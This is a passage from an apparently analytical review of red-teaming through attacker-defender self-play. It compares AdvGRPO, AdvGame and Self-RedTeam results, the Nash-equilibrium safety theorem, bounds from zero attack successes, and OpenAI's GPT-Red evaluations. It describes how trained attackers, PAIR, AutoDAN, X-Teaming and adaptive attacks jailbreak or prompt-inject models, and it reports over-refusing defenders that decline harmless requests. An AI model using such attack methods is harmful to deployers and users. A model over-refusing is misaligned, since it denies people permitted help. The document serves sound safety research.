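| GRPO with separate scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

When both methods learn from separate scores, they perform about equally on HarmBench, and each does better on one of the other two benchmarks. Without the averaged weights, the DPO-style version does worse than GRPO on two of the three. The judge and the weight averaging therefore seem to account for much of the advantage, although each row is a single result. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning and reward design might make GRPO work, and reward design is one of the main things that changed in AdvGRPO.

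Comparing the final defenders across the two papers won't settle the dispute, because the teams used different judges for their safety tests. For the same untrained Qwen model, Paulus and colleagues report an ASR of 31.6% on HarmBench and 69.6% on WildJailbreak, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report 18.8% and 85.9%. A rough correction is to compare the percentage by which each method cut the ASR its own team measured before training. AdvGRPO's cut of 75% on both benchmarks falls between those of AdvGame's GRPO version (53% on HarmBench and 68% on WildJailbreak) and AdvGame's best version (85% and 88%).

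### Whether a stronger attacker makes a safer defender

Preventing the attacker's reward from vanishing helps a developer only if it produces a safer model. Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. With the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate against the defender was lower on all four benchmarks. It fell by about ten percentage points on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on Do-Anything-Now.

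Each figure comes from one run. Before co-training, the larger attacker was only moderately stronger than the smaller one, with success rates of 79.1% and 79.5% on two sets of requests, compared with 72.5% and 69.5%. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, 11.2% compared with 4.4% for the other defender, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more requests in general.

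Self-RedTeam's ablation asks whether the defender needs a learning attacker at all. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran both versions again with extra supervised training on the original model's own ordinary answers, because without it the model's conversational quality dropped sharply. The table gives ASR:

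| Training | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Defender only, with supervised training | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Self-play, with supervised training | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |

In the first pair, self-play beats defender-only training on every benchmark. With the supervised training that a developer would want in practice, the advantage shrinks from about 24 points to 13 on WildJailbreak and disappears on Do-Anything-Now.

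The defender that trained alone on fixed attacks did worse than the self-play defender on most unfamiliar attacks. During training, however, it quickly reached near-perfect scores on its fixed attacks and refused harmful requests more reliably than the self-play defender. Choosing between the methods by their training curves alone would therefore have favoured the wrong one.

Self-play without the supervised data took 44% to 48% longer and used about 50% more training samples. It also changed two things at once, because the defender got fresh attacks and those attacks came from a model that was learning. AdvGame separates these effects better with a run in which the attacker learned only formatting but still wrote new attacks throughout. Letting the attacker also learn to jailbreak cut ASR against the defender from 16.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and from 15.0% to 10.3% on Do-Anything-Now,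 but barely changed it on HarmBench.

A stronger attacker thus seems to help the defender, most clearly on WildJailbreak. That benchmark may overstate how well all these methods work, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam drew their training requests from the same collection, and AdvGRPO drew its harmless requests from there too.

### An experiment that could rank the remedies

A fair test would use one open defender at three levels of robustness, chosen so that an untrained attacker succeeds about 1% of the time, about 0.1% of the time, and not once in 30,000 attempts, which would put the true rate below roughly 0.01%. The same attacker model would train against each level under seven conditions: success-or-failure reward alone, partial credit, a weakened-copy bonus, PISmith's two changes, a defender curriculum, periodic resets, and a mixture of defenders. All seven should treat the KL penalty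 the same way.

Every condition would get the same total number of queries, including queries to weakened copies or easier defenders and those made in earlier stages of a curriculum. Otherwise a remedy could do better just because it had more attempts, as RL-Hammer could because it queried two models for every attack. The researchers would also have to report judge calls, since partial credit may need a more expensive judge.

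Researchers would record how many attempts each attacker needed for its first success, how often it succeeded on new tasks at the end of training, as scored by one strict judge, and how many distinct weaknesses it found. Next they would train identical copies of the defender, each on the same number of attacks from one condition, and check how often each copy refuses harmless requests. Finally, they would use several methods to train new attackers from scratch against each finished defender, because a defender could do well against the original attacker just by memorising its usual attacks.

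With ten seeds, the first stage would take 210 runs. At PISmith's budget of 15,000 queries per run, the stage would need about 3.2 million replies, which is practical for a small open model. For Luna, at the $390 per run estimated earlier, it would cost about $82,000. If the results varied as much as AdvGRPO's did, ten seeds would reliably detect only differences larger than about 15 points.

The researchers would also need to test some remedies in pairs. PISmith's extra weight on successes did little without the entropy bonus, so researchers who tested each remedy alone would have dismissed it. Partial credit might similarly do little by itself at a cold start but speed up each stage of a curriculum. If the best remedy depends on the defender's starting robustness, a developer should switch remedies during training and use the share of informative groups to decide when.

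## Whether a near-zero attack success rate shows a robust defender

Vanishing attacker reward may be a sign that training has worked, although the remedies all treat it as a problem to fix. Developers train defenders to make attacks fail, and an attacker should earn nothing against a defender with no weaknesses left. Liu, Jiang and colleagues support this view with a theorem about the game behind Self-RedTeam, their method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

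### The equilibrium theorem

In this game, the attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The two are at a *Nash equilibrium* if neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

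The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender replies unsafely to some prompt x.
2. An attacker that sent only x would push the average score down to −1, the lowest possible.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching strategy, so the average score must already be −1.
4. The defender could then refuse every prompt, which would raise the average to at least 0. So it can do better by changing its strategy, and the two were not at an equilibrium after all.

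The argument assumes that the attacker can send any prompt and that a refusal always counts as safe. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem does not rule out harmful replies that the reward model misses.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies at random. With random replies, the same reasoning guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies to a prompt score q, the defender can reply unsafely up to q / (1 + q) of the time and still meet that condition, which is about 9% of the time when q is 0.1. If even the best safe reply to a prompt scores 0, the defender cannot meet the condition while giving unsafe replies some of the time.

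The game Liu, Jiang and colleagues use in training differs from the theorem's because it also rewards correct formatting and attacks that stay faithful to the original request. They interpret these extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and claim that the theorem then applies unchanged. But their limits require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts and forbid the defender from refusing them. That seems to rule out the attacker in step 2, which sends only one prompt, and the defender in step 4, which refuses everything. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could probably replace the one in step 4, so it looks like a longer proof could fill this gap.

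*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a narrower version of the theorem, in which the defender is safe on any prompt the equilibrium attacker would send. The proof supports the wider claim, since an attacker could switch to any prompt. However, the narrower version is closer to what a developer can observe, because training tests the defender only on prompts its attacker writes.

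### Why a stalled attacker is not an equilibrium attacker

The theorem describes an equilibrium, where the attacker has no better strategy available, but as Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. The attacker may instead stop improving because all the attacks it tried earned the same reward. Better attacks may exist in that case, but training can't reinforce them unless the attacker writes them.

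The difference is clear from what an attack success rate measures. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes attack x, and s(x) the chance that x succeeds. Then

ASR = Σ π(x) × s(x)

where the sum runs over all possible attacks. A robust defender keeps s(x) low for every attack that an adversary might use. A low ASR shows only that s(x) is low for the attacks this attacker often writes. An attack that works every time, but that the attacker writes once in 100,000 attempts, adds just 0.001 percentage points to the ASR.

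Game theorists measure a player's distance from equilibrium by its *exploitability*, which is how much an opponent could gain by switching to the best possible strategy against it. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes an early co-training method that combined many attackers and defenders to reduce exploitability. But nobody can calculate a language model's exploitability exactly, because that would require the best possible attacker. An attacker's results only set a minimum for the true value, so a failed attacker doesn't show how high it might be.

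Self-RedTeam's own results illustrate the problem. During training, the defender's replies became harmless nearly 100% of the time, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that training was moving towards the safe region the theorem predicts. They then attacked the finished defenders with three methods from other researchers. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single message, AutoDAN optimises one, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several messages. These are the success rates:

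| Defender | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.8% | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 33.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.8% | 10.5% | 66.0% |

All nine figures are lower than before training, so the defenders became safer. But they were still far from safe against every prompt, even though their own attacker had almost stopped succeeding. The theorem doesn't cover X-Teaming, because the game allows only one message, but it does cover PAIR and AutoDAN. The outside attacks also used different judges from the one in training, which could account for part of the gap.

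### Equilibria that are safe but useless

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that even reaching an equilibrium would not show that training had produced a good defender. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts, on which no reply can score above 0. A defender that refuses everything can't improve its score, and the attacker can't lower it, so they are at an equilibrium. The same is true of an ideal defender that refuses these prompts but would answer any harmless question perfectly. The attacker earns the same reward against either, so the developer can't tell from that reward which defender training has produced.

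Self-RedTeam guards against this by penalising the defender for refusing harmless requests. This worked fairly well, with the 14-billion-parameter defender answering 96.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. A method without enough protection can produce something close to the useless equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another kind of safety training, on Llama 3.1 8B. It removed nearly all harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A near-zero ASR is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the developer also reports how often the defender refuses harmless requests.

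### When attacker and defender share weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights, as Self-RedTeam does, weakens the attacker. If both roles use the same weights, each step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. For a small step of size η, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

η × ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

where ∇J_A and ∇J_D are the directions in which the weights should move to improve the attacker and the defender, and the brackets denote their inner product. This is positive if the two directions are similar and negative if they conflict.

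After a successful attack, for example, one part of the update makes the model more likely to write that attack, while another makes it less vulnerable to it. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these parts conflict and leave both roles mediocre. The model becomes consistent with itself, so its attacks no longer test its defences much. The formula shows that the roles affect each other, but whether the effect is large or harmful depends on the two gradients.

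Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each role. To test it, they had attackers from both methods write attacks for 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Attacker | Defender | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
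| Separate adapters | Trained with shared weights | 17% | 18% |
| Shared weights | Trained with separate adapters | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows are the better test of attacker strength because both attackers face the same defender, while in the other two rows the defender changes too. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of two to five percentage points, but the separate-adapter attacker did better in every comparison.

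Stronger attackers didn't consistently produce safer defenders. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 72.1% of the time against the defender with its own adapter and 88.5% against the one with shared weights. With 14 billion parameters the order reversed, at 70.6% for the defender with its own adapter and 66.1% for the one with shared weights. The two setups also differ in how many weights they train. Self-RedTeam trains the full model, while the adapters contain only about 1% to 3% as many weights, and some adapter runs ended up producing nonsense.

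Even so, the attacker results give developers a reason to be cautious about a low attack success rate measured in a run where the attacker and defender share weights. The attacker may be failing because it learned from the same updates as the defender.

### What zero successes can rule out

The attacker that never succeeded in 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra shows how little a count of zero can establish. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

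p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. For 1,800 attempts it gives the 0.17% mentioned earlier, or about 1,700 successes in a million attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million attempts without a success. At the cost per attempt estimated earlier for Terra, that would come to about $195,000.

But the 1,800 attempts were probably not independent, since there were ten attempts on each of 180 tasks. If the attacker always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, ten attempts on a task provide no more information than one. The effective sample is then 180, and the bound rises to about 1.65%. The correct bound is probably between this and the one for independent attempts, since the Luna-trained attacker's few successes against Terra were concentrated in a small share of the tasks.

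The bound's main limitation is that it covers only attacks that this attacker would write, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. When Yin and colleagues tested the attackers that had trained directly against Luna, each failed all 5,600 times, which gives an upper bound of about 0.05% on its success rate if the attempts were independent. Yet the attacker that had first trained on GPT-5-nano succeeded against Luna about two times in three.

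### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

A model's apparent robustness can also vary widely from test to test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested the model at roughly high reasoning effort. In one test, GPT-Red attacked a series of models, beginning with GPT-5.3, in scenarios copied from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition. The attack success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

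GPT-5.6 did less well on other attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the test set. For one set, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the less effective half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more effective half. Other sets came from datasets left out of training, including all those for agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

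Both results need some adjustment before they can be applied to deployed products. OpenAI notes that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes keep any model from a perfect score, so some recorded failures may not be real. The exercise also left out the system-level protections around a deployed model, which makes the success rate higher than a real attacker would achieve. On the other hand, OpenAI trained GPT-Red only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could try out drafts on GPT-5.6, but its weights had not adapted to that model.

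GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, once OpenAI had corrected one grading error. But participants wrote those attacks against earlier models, and people targeting GPT-5.6 itself might find new ones that work.

Two months later, Yin and colleagues published much higher success rates against models from the GPT-5.6 family. The conditions were different in nearly every respect:

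| | OpenAI's exercise | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra |
| Reasoning effort | Roughly high | Medium |
| Benchmark | Competition scenarios | AgentDyn |
| Attacker | GPT-Red, with trial queries | Small Qwen model trained against the defender |
| Attempts counted | Average over all attempts | Best of ten attempts per case |
| Success rate | Below 4% | 93.8% (Luna) and 45.0% (Terra) |

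The results therefore don't contradict each other. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If an attack succeeds 4% of the time and every case is equally hard, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 34% of the time. The comparable AgentDyn figures are the single-attempt rates, 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Reasoning effort is unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap, because Terra did only slightly better at high effort. The variant, the benchmark and the attacker could each explain it, and separating them would require running both attackers on the same scenarios against the same model.

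OpenAI expects robustness and attacker training to reinforce each other, because each more robust model gives the next attacker a better learning signal. This can continue only while some attacks succeed. At a 4% success rate, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would provide a learning signal under success-or-failure reward, which is enough for another round of training. At much lower rates, further progress would require one of the remedies for vanishing reward.

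### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

Published defenses give another reason to doubt near-zero attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of whose developers had reported success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

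"The Attacker Moves Second" tests defenses with four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning with GRPO, a search in which a language model modifies earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Each defense faced the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work, with a large computing budget. Successful attacks were also checked by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring program. Against two defenses that change how the model receives its instructions, a benchmark's standard attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while the language-model search had a success rate above 95%.

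This is strong evidence that a low success rate can reflect a weak test, but it is less direct evidence about stalled attackers. The original developers had mostly tested with fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs, so their near-zero figures didn't come from a trained attacker whose reward had vanished. Three of the 12 defenses involved training a model on attacks, which is closer to the case here. Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defense could be broken at all, with little attention to the resources required, so a defense they broke may still stop an adversary with fewer resources.

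### Checks that can separate the two cases

When an attacker stops succeeding, the developer can run further tests to find out why. Several of these tests can show that the defender is still vulnerable, but none can prove that it is robust.

The easiest check is to run the attacker on earlier versions of the defender. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known problem with self-play, in which a player overfits to a single opponent and forgets how to beat past versions. If the attacker now fails against a defender it used to beat, it has probably lost skill, and its failure against the current defender is little evidence of robustness. The judge or the test program could also have stopped working, so the developer should replay some stored attacks that worked on the earlier defender. If they still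 succeed, the problem is the attacker.

An attacker that still beats older defenders has kept its old skills, but it may be stalled because the current defender has learned to resist exactly those skills. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several models and found that they worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. That is good evidence that the newer models resist these attacks better, but it doesn't show whether they have other weaknesses.

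Attackers from other training runs provide a second source of evidence. Testing against them requires no new training, and a single successful attack reveals a weakness that the defender's own attacker missed. The tests by La Malfa and colleagues and the Active Attacks cross-test both used such attackers. A developer without other runs could borrow an attacker, such as the one AdvGame produces, which Paulus and colleagues describe as a general-purpose red-teaming model that can probe any defender.

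Failure by these attackers is harder to interpret. Attacks often don't transfer between models, even models from the same developer. Attackers trained by similar methods may also share blind spots, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. The developer should prefer attackers that differ in their starting model, their training method and the defenders they have faced.

A check that takes more compute is to freeze the defender and train a fresh attacker against it. The new attacker has none of the old one's habits and, unlike an attacker borrowed from another run, can adapt to this defender. If it succeeds, the old attacker had stalled, but if it fails, it may only have had a cold start, as happened to the attackers trained directly against Luna and Terra. The developer should therefore help the fresh attacker get started, for example by training it first against earlier versions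 of the defender. If it beats every earlier version and then makes no progress against the final one, the case for robustness is much stronger, though still limited to what this kind of attacker can learn within the budget.

Human testers can try attacks that no trained attacker model would write. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. Automated attackers have improved since then. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 as the defender in the 2025 competition's scenarios, a single attack written by GPT-5.5 worked about as often as one written by a person, and GPT-Red did substantially better than both. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find kinds of attack that it never tries.

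Testing with people is expensive, and the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they try, so a few testers failing in an afternoon is weak evidence of robustness. When testers succeed, their attacks can also help diagnose the attacker model. The developer has the attacker's weights, so it can calculate how likely the attacker was to write each successful attack. If those probabilities are extremely small, the attacker had no realistic chance of finding the weakness through more of the same training.
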